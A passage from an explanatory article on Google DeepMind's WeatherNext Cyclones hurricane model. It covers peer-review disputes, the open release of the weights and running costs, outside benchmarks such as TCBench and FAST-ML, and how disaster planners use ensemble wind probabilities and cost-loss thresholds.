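The choice of decade also makes the comparison more demanding than it sounds. HWRF gained its 31 hours during the heavy investment that began around 2010, which was fast progress by historical standards.

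"A decade of progress" is thus a reasonable summary for track and for Atlantic intensity if it refers to individual models. It doesn't describe the improvement in public forecasts, because official forecasts already combined several models with human judgement. In the Atlantic in 2025, WeatherNext Cyclones was only about nine hours ahead of those forecasts at three days.

The new model also could not have made this decade's worth of progress without the progress of earlier decades. Alet and colleagues note that it learned from ECMWF's analyses and so benefited from the same advances that improved ENS.

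### Missed storms and new storms

A referee warned that matched comparisons strongly favour "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. In the two-model example, model B gets the same score as model A despite wrongly ending two storms. The referee asked for each system's hit rate, the share of real storms it predicted.

The developers declined, replying that another part of the study, which measures the forecasts' economic value, includes every storm in the records and does not require the models to agree. A model that missed many storms would show less value in that analysis. They also argued that a hit rate would be unfair to HAFS, because NOAA may not run it for every storm and each missing run would look like a missed storm.

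The first part of the reply is convincing for ENS and GenCast, which are included in the economic test. HAFS is not, so the study has no comparison with HAFS that counts missed storms. The concern about fairness applies only to regional models, so the team could have published hit rates for the three global systems. Readers could then have seen whether WeatherNext Cyclones misses fewer storms or only locates them more accurately.

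Storm formation is a larger gap in the study. According to the first draft, the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of tropical cyclones. A referee pointed out that researchers disagree about when a cyclone begins, and asked for at least one test of whether the model correctly predicted when and where cyclones formed, preferably for each ocean.

The developers removed the sentence instead of adding the test. They said the economic test covers formation indirectly, since a model must predict a new storm to warn of its winds. They also called the recorded time and place of formation particularly noisy. NHC forecasters outside the team had asked the developers not to rely on the centre's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, so that future versions could give an independent opinion.

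The researchers expected their model to do much better than ENS, which they described as overly sensitive, meaning it tends to predict storms that never form. This is plausible because WeatherNext Cyclones learned from records of what experts counted as a cyclone, but it remains an expectation. A combined score can't distinguish a model that misses new storms from one that predicts them in the wrong place.

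Weather Lab's expert mode shows forecasters possible future storms, so they need to know how often these early signals are right. The study does not provide a measure of this.

### Forecasts beyond five days

The model forecasts cyclones up to 15 days ahead, and the draft's abstract emphasized this range. However, a referee found little evidence in the text to support forecasts beyond day five.

The developers answered that they had gone as far as each comparison allowed. HAFS forecasts end after about five and a half days, so the team dropped HAFS at that point and continued to seven days. Few cyclones last longer than a week. In a worldwide test on storms from 2023, the team could score 1,552 track forecasts at one day but only 414 at seven days. The tests of track and wind probabilities go to ten days, where ENS's cyclone tracks end. Only the tests of everyday weather cover all 15 days.

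These are good reasons for the missing results, but without those results the study doesn't show whether the cyclone forecasts for days 11 to 15 are better than a guess based on past storms. A lack of rivals doesn't fully explain the omission, because the team could have used such a guess as a baseline.

The best-known long-range example is a forecast for Cyclone Alfred that Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted when it launched Weather Lab. The forecast was made while Alfred was a Category 3 cyclone in the Coral Sea. The model's average track correctly took the storm ashore near Brisbane, Australia, seven days later and showed it weakening quickly. The forecast is impressive, but it is a single case that the company chose, and its seven-day lead time is well short of 15 days.

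### Whether the problem is solved

The referee who raised most of these points also worried about the paper's effect on other researchers. The draft said little about its limitations at a time of cuts to public weather services, and readers might conclude that AI had solved cyclone forecasting and no further research was needed. The referee suggested discussing the quality of starting data, the uneven records from different oceans and the need for better rainfall forecasts.

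The developers expanded the conclusion and softened its language, changing "overcomes" to "addresses" in their claim about the model and a long-standing challenge. They also called cyclone forecasting a fertile field for AI research.

The referee was not satisfied, because much of tropical meteorology uses little or no AI. In the second round, the developers replied that they needed stronger grounds to make firm statements about the future of such research. They said they had talked informally at conferences about how AI and physics-based methods could coexist, and that the limitations in the paper left room for both.

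In the study's own results, the model's intensity errors still grow with the strength of the storm, so its intensity forecasts are least accurate for the most dangerous hurricanes. Three days before the study appeared, Maier-Gerber and colleagues at ECMWF still described intensity as a much greater challenge for AI models than track.

Rainfall forecasting is further from being solved. The network predicts rainfall, but the study's scorecards don't include it, and a forecast of track, wind speed and wind radii would have given people in southwestern Haiti little idea of the floods that Melissa caused there. WeatherNext Cyclones also still depends on physics-based research, because every forecast starts from an analysis that ECMWF makes with a physics-based model.

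## The open release and what it takes to run the model

Google published the model's code and weights (the numbers the networks learned in training) on 6 August 2026, the day the *Nature* study appeared. Anyone can now download the networks behind the 2025 hurricane forecasts and run them independently of Google.

### What Google published

Google DeepMind released two full-size models: WeatherNext Cyclones, and WeatherNext 2, the general weather model it put into live use in October 2025. They have the same design, but WeatherNext 2 also predicts winds 100 metres above the ground, according to Hugging Face. A small version, WeatherNext 2-mini, is for people with little computing power. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini* and the site's pages for the larger models give these details:

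| Model | Grid spacing | Training data end in | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 28 km | 2022, 2023 or 2024 | Four for each end year |
| WeatherNext 2 | 28 km | 2024 | Four |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | 111 km | 2022 or 2023 | One for each end year |

The different end years let outsiders repeat the study's tests on storms that the networks never saw in training.

Google's page for developers lists model code, weights, sample data, and notebooks for running the code in a web browser. The code and notebooks have an Apache 2.0 licence, and everything else has a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence. Both allow people to use, change and share the material, even commercially, if they keep the required notices and credits. A weather service can therefore use the model in its daily work without paying Google. But Google offers no warranty, so the service bears the risk of any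 faults.

Google's descriptions of the release list sample data, but not the full training data or a complete program for training the model. A team repeating the training could get ERA5 and the IBTrACS storm records from public archives, but would have to prepare the data and rebuild part of the process.

### What the referees had asked for

The first draft of the study came with much less code. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee wrote that the code was not enough to understand the model's design or training. Another said that nobody could run it without a list of the software it needed, and asked for a version of manageable size. A third asked whether Google planned to release its training and evaluation code. This referee warned that regional forecasting centres elsewhere would make slower progress if the code stayed with Google DeepMind and the NHC.

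The referees did not all agree that the code was sufficient. One thought it was, because a reader could conceivably combine it with the public GraphCast code to train and run a similar model.

For the second round of review, the developers supplied a notebook that a referee ran without difficulty, but it still lacked the network's architecture and weights. The August release included both, and the small version of the model met the request for one that people could try.

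The referees also asked what hardware the model used and how long it took to train and run. Alet and colleagues provide this information only for running the model. Their supplement describes the training stages in detail, but its section on computing needs doesn't say what hardware they used for training or how long it took.

### The cost of a forecast

Gizmodo's award article said that weather services without the computing power for traditional forecasting could use the model. Whether they can depends on how many forecasts they need. The table gives run times from Alet and colleagues and Hugging Face, with two estimates based on them:

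| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-day forecast, full model | One TPU, Google's AI chip | About 1 minute |
| Live 50-member ensemble | 64 TPUs | About 1 minute |
| Extra forecasts for 1,000 members | 256 TPUs | About 4 minutes (estimate) |
| One 15-day forecast, full model | Ordinary processor | About 96 minutes (estimate) |
| One 15-day forecast, small version | One older TPU | 20–25 seconds |

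For the live ensemble, Google runs 64 forecasts at once, 16 from each network, and keeps 50. The 1,000-member ensemble, which captures rarer outcomes, needs another 960 forecasts. With 256 chips, each chip runs about four of them, one after another.

A weather service with a single chip of the same kind could produce 50 forecasts in about 50 minutes, well within the six hours between forecast cycles. A thousand forecasts would take about 17 hours, and two newer cycles would have begun by then.

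An ordinary processor is much slower. In Hugging Face's test, one six-hour step took 96 seconds, so a five-day forecast would take about 32 minutes. The processor could finish 11 of these forecasts in six hours, enough to show some of the possible tracks but far short of a 50-member ensemble. The computer also needs about 50 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have. A larger ensemble doesn't need more memory if its members run one at a time.

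The small version runs in a free online notebook and needs only an older graphics processor. It is less accurate than the full model, and Alet and colleagues found that its ensemble spreads too widely at short lead times, which makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable. They describe it mainly as a demonstration, so a weather service would need to test it much more before basing warnings on it.

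The model is certainly much cheaper to run than a physics-based ensemble, but Google DeepMind's announcement does not compare their running costs, so the exact saving is unclear. Gomez and colleagues note that physics-based models need a supercomputer to represent cyclones at even barely adequate resolution. For their own tests, they used archived forecasts from the ECMWF and NOAA ensembles, partly because they lacked the computing power to run such ensembles.

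Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *FAST-ML* that training WeatherNext Cyclones took 1,960 TPU-days, or about a month on 64 chips. On similar chips, the same computing time would produce the live 50-member ensemble four times a day for about 30 years. Even if this outside estimate is off by a factor of several, training takes far more computing than running the model. Because Google published the weights, other users can run the model without training it themselves.

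### What a weather service still needs

Only the last stage of the forecast is "low-compute". Each run starts from two ECMWF analyses, six hours apart, and ECMWF needs satellites, weather stations and a supercomputer to make them. A country that runs the model itself still has to wait for these analyses, so its forecasts would not come out much earlier than Google's.

The developers fine-tuned the networks on ECMWF's operational data, so the model could do worse with another centre's analysis if that analysis has different biases. A service that wanted to switch would have to test the other analysis on past storms first.

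The tracker also needs forecasters' real-time reports of where existing storms are, which rely on satellites and, in a few regions, aircraft. Forecasters need a good estimate of a storm's current wind speed too. If the estimate is 20 knots too low, adjusting the model's output to match it will carry that error into the forecast.

To keep the system working, engineers must download the analyses on time, convert them to the right format, run the networks every six hours and notice when something fails. Even the adapted version on Hugging Face takes some expertise, because it requires an unreleased version of a software library and does not include the tracker, which users have to get from Google's original code.

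The model predicts one-minute average winds, as in US records, but many weather services use ten-minute averages in public warnings. These services would need to convert the forecasts and compare them with their own records before choosing warning thresholds.

A service that only wants to see the forecasts can use Google's Weather Lab website and avoid most of the work of running the model. Running it is more useful to a service that wants to adapt it, combine it with local data, or avoid depending on a company's website during an emergency.

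### Who is using it

In 2025, Google ran the model for the NHC, its best-documented user, and sent the centre the results. In its August announcement, Google DeepMind also thanks the UK Met Office and the Colorado State University institute whose researchers helped write the study. It says "weather agencies around the world" contributed, but does not name the others or say whether any of them run the model themselves.

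The clearest example of the published weights in use is the Hugging Face version, which a developer adapted for a widely used AI software library. The developer checked it with one six-hour forecast from 7 October 2024. The forecast's average error in sea-level pressure was about 0.5 millibars, compared with 2.6 for a forecast of no change. This is a good sign that the adapted networks work, but it is little evidence of how well they forecast cyclones.

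Researchers have also begun to build on the model. Wang and colleagues used its full weather maps for the 2025 season in their work on TC-Next, a small network that makes short-range cyclone forecasts. They probably generated the maps from the published weights, since they used storm records downloaded on 18 August 2026, 12 days after the release.

Neither example shows a national weather service issuing warnings from its own copy. The release makes this possible, but weather services have had only a few months to install the model, check it on local storms and train forecasters to use it.

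### TCBench: a test on every ocean

Outside researchers could test the model's forecasts before the weights were released, because Weather Lab already offered past forecasts for download. Gomez and colleagues used them in TCBench, a public benchmark that compares cyclone forecasts with storm records from around the world. The benchmark covers forecasts of 2023 storms up to five days ahead.

WeatherNext Cyclones had the smallest track errors at most lead times and predicted intensity much better than most other models. In the North Atlantic, its five-day track score, a distance-based version of CRPS, was 218 km, compared with 405 km for NOAA's global ensemble, GEFS.

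The ensemble's track forecasts were usually too tightly clustered. The researchers drew a circle around the average forecast position, sized to hold about 70% of the members. If the ensemble were reliable, the circle would also contain the real storm 70% of the time. In the North Atlantic, it did at four days, but it contained the storm less often at every other lead time they reported.

For rapid intensification, the researchers counted a forecast as an alarm if at least 30% of the members predicted it. These are the results for all oceans and lead times together:

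| Model | Cases it caught | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 49% | 43% |
| Pangu-Weather with a learned correction | 69% | 46% |
| GenCast | 6% | 64% |
| GEFS | 0.3% | 60% |
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0.1% | 92% |

At these rates, if rapid intensification occurred in 100 cases, WeatherNext Cyclones would raise about 85 alarms, and 49 would be correct. The global physics-based ensembles would catch almost none. The corrected version of Pangu-Weather caught more, but it had an unfair advantage because its forecasts started from ERA5, which is not available in real time. Its developers also expect it to raise more false alarms in live use.

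The model did much worse in the North Atlantic. Its critical success index for rapid intensification was 0.037, compared with 0.152 for the regional model HMON and 0.041 for a forecast that each storm would keep its current strength. A constant-strength forecast can score above zero because some of the 24-hour periods began before the forecast did and included strengthening that had already happened.

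These results cover one season in one ocean, and not all models were scored on the same cases. Still, they are another reason to keep using regional models to forecast rapid intensification, as the NHC does.

TCBench also gives some idea of how often the model loses a storm, which a *Nature* referee had asked about. Worldwide, the researchers could score the model's forecasts of rapid intensification in 45% of cases, about the same as for GEFS and slightly more than for ECMWF's ensemble. In the North Atlantic, they could score at most about 2,000 of the model's forecasts out of roughly 5,500, compared with more than 3,000 for GEFS.

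Some of the missing cases may be storms the model wrongly ended. Others may be gaps in the available forecasts, or forecasts that continued after the real storm had died. The counts therefore don't show whether the model misses more Atlantic storms than GEFS.

### FAST-ML: a simpler model with an advantage

FAST-ML forecasts only a hurricane's intensity, so the track has to come from another model. It treats the hurricane as a heat engine and uses two equations, one for the storm's wind speed and one for the moisture in its core. A neural network estimates how strongly the surrounding winds can push in dry air, which weakens the storm.

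Xiao and colleagues trained it on Atlantic storms from 2003 to 2021 and compared it with WeatherNext Cyclones on selected storms from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the highest wind speed, in knots, in each model's average forecast:

| Storm | Observed | FAST-ML | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helene (2024) | 120 | 108 | 114 |
| Rafael (2024) | 105 | 108 | 87 |
| Milton (2024) | 155 | 108 | 98 |
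| Beryl (2024) | 145 | 119 | 96 |
| Nadine (2024) | 50 | 53 | about 115 |
| Flossie (2025) | 105 | 102 | 79 |

FAST-ML came closer for five of the six storms, but the comparison is uneven. In these tests, FAST-ML took the actual surrounding weather from ERA5, while WeatherNext Cyclones had to forecast it. For Milton and Beryl, FAST-ML also used WeatherNext Cyclones' track forecasts.

The researchers ran FAST-ML on real GEFS weather forecasts for two storms in the comparison, Flossie and Priscilla. They describe the results as competitive, but two storms are too few to tell which model would do better in live use.

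Nadine's remnants crossed Central America and contributed to Hurricane Kristy, a Category 5 storm in the eastern Pacific. WeatherNext Cyclones' forecast for Nadine looks like a serious false alarm, but it may have followed the same disturbance into the Pacific. If so, the high winds it predicted were not simply a mistake.

For Hurricanes Milton and Beryl, the model's average forecast fell about 50 knots short of each storm's observed peak. Averaging explains some of the shortfall, but a forecaster who looked only at the average would have badly underestimated both hurricanes.

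FAST-ML can produce 200 forecasts in under three minutes on one computer with 32 processor cores and a graphics processor. A weather service could use it to explore how strong a storm might become along each track forecast by WeatherNext Cyclones. The service would first need to widen the spread of FAST-ML's forecasts, which was far too narrow at only 20–35% of their typical error.

### TC-Next: correcting the first day

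Wang and colleagues' test of TC-Next on western Pacific storms suggests that WeatherNext Cyclones' short-range intensity errors arise mostly at the start of the forecast. With real-time storm estimates, the average error of the model's own tracker was already 8 knots after six hours and grew by only 1.5 knots over the next 18 hours. TC-Next, which starts with the storm's observed wind speed, had errors as low as 3.9 knots.

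Most of the tracker's error therefore seems to come from misjudging the storm's initial strength, not from failing to predict how it will change. The study did not compare TC-Next with a forecast that had the NHC's usual adjustment, which would remove part of this error and probably make TC-Next's advantage smaller.

Training TC-Next took about 65 minutes on one machine with Google's chips, and Google provided the computing time. A weather service with good local storm records could train a similar add-on for its own waters at little cost, without retraining the global model.

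## How disaster planners use the probabilities

Port and hospital managers need to know how likely damaging winds are at their location and how soon those winds could arrive. Unlike a storm's average track, WeatherNext Cyclones' ensemble lets them estimate both, because every member includes the storm's position and wind radii every six hours.

### From an ensemble to a wind map

To make a map, a program takes one member at one forecast time and marks every place within the storm's wind radii. If 34-knot winds reach 100 nautical miles northeast of the centre but only 60 southwest, a town 80 nautical miles to the northeast is marked, but a town the same distance to the southwest is not. The program repeats this for every time in the forecast and joins the marked areas into a swath covering everywhere the member's 34-knot winds reach.

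The program then counts the members whose swath covers a given town. If 15 of 50 do, the town has a 30% chance of 34-knot winds. Repeating the count for 50 and 64 knots produces two more maps. Google DeepMind illustrates the method with Hurricane Milton (2024), using 1,000 members to map the local chances of tropical-storm-force and hurricane-force winds.

A town's chance of being hit can be low even when a disaster nearby is almost certain. If a hurricane crosses an island in all 50 ensemble members, but its swath covers only a third of the island in each one, the average chance of being hit across the island is about 33%.

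The percentage also depends on the period it covers. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities* come in three forms. Suppose 34-knot winds first reach the town on day three in 10 of the 50 members and on day four in another 5. In 4 of the first 10, they last into day four. The town would then have these chances:

| Form | What it measures | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Winds arrive by the end of day four | 30% |
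| Onset | Winds first arrive on day four | 10% |
| Incremental | Winds blow at some point during day four | 18% |

The NHC has published wind probabilities since 2006, but it builds its scenarios from past forecast errors. CIRA, the Colorado State University institute that helped develop the method, explains it in *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities*. The program creates 1,000 plausible tracks by randomly sampling errors from the past five years, then counts how many of the resulting wind swaths cover each point on a grid. *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*, by DeMaria, Sharp and Winters, describes such forecasts for up to five days ahead.

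With this method, WeatherNext Cyclones affects the official probabilities mainly by improving the official forecast, which is at the centre of the 1,000 tracks. Even if that forecast becomes much more accurate, the spread of the tracks will narrow only as newer seasons replace older ones in the five-year record.

An ensemble from a weather model can also show that a storm has two or more distinct possible paths. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that ENS's forecasts for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 split into separate clusters a few days ahead. Scenarios built around a single official forecast would probably not show such a split.

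The two kinds of map may also define a hit differently. Wind radii give the furthest distance that winds reach in each quarter of the storm, so some places inside them never get winds that strong. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities Products* explains that the center's program reduces the radii to an average extent so that the percentages give a place's chance of experiencing the winds. The tests by Alet and colleagues appear to count a place as hit if it lies within the recorded radii. Percentages calculated that way would tend to be higher, so planners shouldn't apply a threshold designed for one map to the other.

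### The hours each action needs

US emergency managers time evacuations by working backwards from the expected arrival of 34-knot winds. Many use HURREVAC, a program that combines NHC forecasts and storm surge modelling with local clearance times (FEMA, 2024). A clearance time is how long people need to leave a threatened area. An older guide to the program, *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials*, explains that HURREVAC calculates when the winds will arrive and uses the clearance time to estimate when officials must decide whether to evacuate.

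Suppose the winds are forecast to arrive in 60 hours and the clearance time is 36 hours. Officials then have 24 hours to order an evacuation. If the winds arrive 12 hours early in a fifth of the ensemble's members, there is a 20% chance that officials have only 12 hours. In that case, waiting six hours for another forecast would use half the time left.

Clearance times depend on how many people have to leave and which roads they can use. Florida's Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program models clearance times separately for each evacuation level and includes scenarios that county emergency managers choose. The *Disaster Management Manual* from PIARC, the World Road Association, describes how some US states run all lanes of a highway in one direction during a mass evacuation, which officials also need time to set up.

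Ports prepare for storms on a fixed timetable. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Port Conditions* sets condition Whiskey when National Weather Service advisories predict sustained gale-force winds within 72 hours, X-ray at 48 hours and Yankee at 24, with Zulu as the final stage. The Coast Guard's *Severe Weather Safety Planning for Vessels and Facilities* (2026), the plan for the Houston-Galveston area, puts Zulu at 12 hours and adds a stage before Whiskey, at 96 hours.

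When Tropical Storm Lala threatened Hawaii in August 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) scheduled Hawaii County's commercial ports to move to port condition Yankee at 8 pm on 13 August and to Zulu 12 hours later. The Coast Guard restricts incoming ships from Yankee onwards. It sets these conditions by the forecast arrival time of the winds rather than by a percentage chance, so a better ensemble would change a port's timetable only if it changed the official forecast.

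Actions that take longer have to start earlier, when the forecast is less certain. For example, managers of a hospital that needs 60 hours to move its patients might have to decide when the chance of hurricane-force winds is 15%. Managers of a shelter that needs 24 hours to open can wait a day and a half longer, by which time the chance may have risen to 70% or fallen to almost nothing.

Aid agencies try to settle such questions before a storm forms. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, has worked with partners on using forecasts to release money and start agreed actions before a hazard strikes. The UN's emergency fund has expanded this approach since 2020. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action* lists the requirements in the UN's definition of anticipatory action: a pre-agreed trigger, pre-agreed activities, and prearranged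 funding.

An agency might set a trigger that releases cash when a district's chance of 64-knot winds exceeds 40% three days ahead. To choose the 40% threshold, the agency needs past forecasts from the same model to check how often the trigger would have released money and how often a storm followed. If the developers upgrade the model, the agency has to repeat the check.

Agencies also have to estimate how the winds will affect people. *Ahead of the Storm*, an initiative of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, aims to predict "what the weather will do to children". UNICEF says that humanitarian teams have more forecasts than ever, but that turning alerts into specific local action is still difficult.

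### Who uses the model directly

The model's documented direct users are mainly forecasters. Alet and colleagues report that the UK Met Office and the NHC used the live forecasts in 2025. Most emergency managers and ports get the model's information through official forecasts, as Jamaican officials did before Hurricane Melissa.

Some planners may also consult Weather Lab informally, despite Google DeepMind's advice to rely on national weather services.

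Google also supplies forecasts directly to aid organisations, but the documented cases involve its flood forecasts rather than WeatherNext Cyclones. Google's *Towards a world where no one is surprised by a natural disaster* reports that GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee used the flood forecasts in Nigeria and Bangladesh to distribute emergency cash before the water rose.

Insurers have begun to evaluate these models. Chalumeau and colleagues, most of whom work at the insurer AXA, tested WeatherNext 2's ordinary weather maps, which lack the separate storm output of WeatherNext Cyclones.

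The researchers selected 53 storms from 2025 that reached hurricane strength and scored the location forecasts for the 41 with enough usable data. For about 90% of those 41 storms, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than ENS to the area around the storm's actual position. The average difference in scores means that WeatherNext 2 put roughly two and a half times as much probability there as ENS did.

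Peak winds on the model's maps were too weak, as in earlier AI models, so an insurer who estimated damage directly from those maps would tend to underestimate it. The test also covered only storms that became hurricanes, so it can't measure how often the model would cause a false alarm.

### When a 10% chance is enough

Suppose protecting a warehouse costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if a hurricane hit. With a 5% chance of a hit, the expected savings are $500,000, so protection isn't worth the money. With a 20% chance, they are $2 million, so it is. The break-even point is 10%, and the owner should protect the warehouse whenever the chance of a hit is higher than that.

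The threshold is called the cost-loss ratio:

cost-loss ratio = cost of protection ÷ loss without protection = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

An owner who follows this rule will often protect the warehouse from a hurricane that misses. At a 15% chance, this happens 85% of the time, but protection still costs less on average.

Relative economic value measures how much money a forecast saves someone who follows such a rule. Imagine that storms threaten the warehouse 100 times and hit it five times. The forecast chance exceeds 10% on 15 occasions, including four of the five hits. These are the total costs of four policies:

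| Policy | Protection | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Always protect | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Protect when the chance exceeds 10% | $15 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Protect only before the five hits | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |

Without a forecast, the owner's cheapest policy is never to protect, which costs $50 million. A perfect forecast would save $45 million of that, and the actual forecast saves $25 million, so its relative economic value is 25 ÷ 45, or 0.56. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that saves nothing scores 0.

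The same forecast can be worth much less to an owner whose protection costs more. If protection cost $4 million each time, acting on those 15 occasions would cost $70 million including the missed hit, which is more than the cost of never protecting. That owner should act only when the chance of a hit exceeds 40%. Planners therefore benefit more from a percentage, which each can compare with their own threshold, than from a single yes-or-no warning.

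Alet and colleagues calculated the relative economic value of forecasts of the storm's path and of winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots. They covered lead times of 3, 5, 7 and 10 days and cost-loss ratios from 0.1% to 100%. WeatherNext Cyclones had significantly more value than ENS at many of these lead times. The 7- and 10-day comparisons use only two of the four daily forecasts, because ENS's other two stop after about six days.

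For each cost-loss ratio, the researchers tried every possible probability threshold and reported the best result. The warehouse owner would have to choose a threshold before the storm, so the published values are the most that planners could gain. This method also improves the results of badly calibrated models. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% chance of a hit in cases where hits occur 10% of the time. For a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the test can correct the error by using 5% as the threshold, but a planner who trusted the model's percentages would use 10%.

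The calculation treats each decision as final, although a planner with time to spare can wait for the next forecast. It also counts only money. *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites* (Gulati, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) applies cost-loss models to individual places and considers injuries as well as damage. Officials deciding whether to order an evacuation would also have to weigh the danger of moving frail people and the chance that a false alarm will lead residents to ignore the next order.

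### Checking the percentages

The 10% rule works only if the model's percentages are right. In a well-calibrated model, events with a forecast chance of 30% happen about 30% of the time. If they happen 50% of the time, the model's forecasts are too low, and planners will sometimes fail to protect places when they should.

Researchers use a reliability diagram to check whether events happen as often as forecast. Alet and colleagues sorted the forecasts into groups by probability, such as 20–30%, and plotted how often the event happened in each group against that group's average forecast probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal line where the two are equal. If a group of 200 forecasts averaged 24% and the event followed 48 of them, its point would be on the line.

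In charts covering forecasts up to 10 days ahead, WeatherNext Cyclones' wind probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS, and its track probabilities were more reliable than those of both ENS and GenCast.

A forecast can be reliable without being useful. If 5% of the hurricanes that threaten a town hit it, a forecast of 5% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone decide when to act. A forecast scores well on relative economic value only if it separates the dangerous storms from the others.

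Average calibration can also look good when probabilities are too high in one ocean and too low in another, because the errors cancel out when researchers pool the results. In the TCBench tests, the model's North Atlantic track forecasts were too tightly clustered at most lead times. An agency that sets a trigger for one country should therefore check the model's record in the surrounding waters, although few places have had enough storms to measure it precisely.

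### What 1,000 members add

In 2025, the model produced 50 forecasts at a time. Google DeepMind increased this to 1,000 for the 2026 season, so that the ensemble would include rare but serious outcomes. If the members are independent, the chance that all of them miss an outcome is:

chance that all miss = (1 − chance of the outcome)^number of members

For an outcome with a 1% chance and 50 members, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%. The table gives the results for both ensemble sizes:

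| Chance of the outcome | All 50 members miss it | All 1,000 members miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1% | About 60% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |

The larger ensemble matters most to planners for whom a hit would be catastrophic. A hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5% should act on a 1% chance of a hit, but the smallest nonzero chance a 50-member ensemble can give is 2%. A 1,000-member ensemble can give probabilities in steps of 0.1%.

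A larger ensemble also makes ordinary percentages less noisy. Suppose the model's underlying chance of a hit on the warehouse is 15%, high enough that the owner should act. An ensemble of 50 would show 10% or less about 22% of the time, purely because of which members the program drew. With 1,000 members, this would almost never happen.

Hurricane Melissa is a poor example of the benefit of a larger ensemble, because three days before landfall about 40 of the 50 members already predicted that it would reach Category 5. Google DeepMind mentions Melissa's rapid intensification as the sort of event that a larger ensemble captures, but the extra members would have helped more with a storm that only one member in 200 predicted.

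Adding ensemble members can't correct a model that assigns a storm the wrong probability. Suppose a catastrophic track really has a 1% chance, but the model produces it only once in 10,000 forecasts. An ensemble of 1,000 forecasts would then fail to include that track about 90% of the time. With ten million members, the estimate would be very close to 0.01%, which is still 100 times too low.

The ensemble members are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they come from only four networks trained on the same data. If that data contains too few examples of a certain kind of storm, all four networks could underestimate its probability.

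### Storms stronger than any in the training data

This problem is most serious for gray swans, the rare storms that Lapointe said the model tackles with its 1,000 scenarios. That claim is fair for rare storms that the model produces about as often as they occur in reality, but it remains unclear whether the model can produce a storm stronger than any it has learned from.

The clearest experiment on this used NVIDIA's FourCastNet, an older AI model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of it. The first was trained on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The second was trained without any sample that had a tropical pressure below 988 millibars, which removed roughly all the Category 3–5 storms and a quarter of the data. The third lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong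 storms, to show whether a smaller training set alone would make the forecasts worse.

Researchers trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each version made 255 forecasts per storm, with slightly different starting weather. The versions trained on strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though their predicted storms were still somewhat too weak.

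The version trained without strong storms failed to predict them. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened the storm towards the strengths in that data. None of its realistic forecasts reached the lowest pressure recorded for these storms. In a few forecasts, the pressure fell to 970 millibars, the study's threshold for Category 5, but only because those forecasts had become unstable and were about to break down.

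This version was as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather and the storms' tracks, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the failure. Running thousands of forecasts didn't help, because the model had not learned how such storms develop.

The researchers had more success when they removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms could still forecast Category 5 storms there, though usually less well than the full version. It had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere.

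These results don't show that WeatherNext Cyclones would fail in the same way. FourCastNet is older and was trained differently. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on records of many Category 5 storms, so another storm of that strength isn't a gray swan for it. But the same test would require retraining WeatherNext Cyclones without the strongest storms, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

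The model's success with Hurricane Melissa doesn't show whether it can forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Melissa was unprecedented for Jamaica, but the model's training years include Hurricane Allen of 1980, which was equally strong.

A later study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models can sometimes predict events more extreme than any in their training data for the area. In April 2024, Dubai had almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as the highest amount for the area in that data, but GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model still predicted the storm well five days ahead. The researchers think the models learned from similar storms that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the world. They found no evidence that the models had worked out the extreme amount from weaker storms near Dubai.

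An AI model that forecasts one local record well may still forecast others poorly. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind around the world. ECMWF's physics-based model beat GraphCast and two other AI models at nearly all lead times, and the AI models' errors were larger the further an event exceeded the old record.

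Those AI models each make a single forecast, and the test didn't focus on cyclones. The researchers didn't test any ensemble models, but they expect similar trouble with unprecedented events because those models learn from the same historical data.

Planners can still prepare for a storm without knowing its exact chance. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting weather that would turn an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. In its main example, Hurricane Fiona (2022) turns west and hits the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Fiona's central pressure in this scenario is more than 20 millibars lower than Sandy's was. A city or an insurer could use such a scenario to test its plans. The scenario is only as realistic as the weather model behind it, and the method doesn't show how likely the storm is.

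### Surge, floods and local rain

A map of wind probabilities doesn't show the danger from storm surge, the rise in sea level when a storm's winds push water ashore. US coastal evacuation zones reflect how vulnerable each area is to surge. According to PIARC, emergency managers choose which zones to evacuate by considering the storm's intensity, path and speed, along with the tides.

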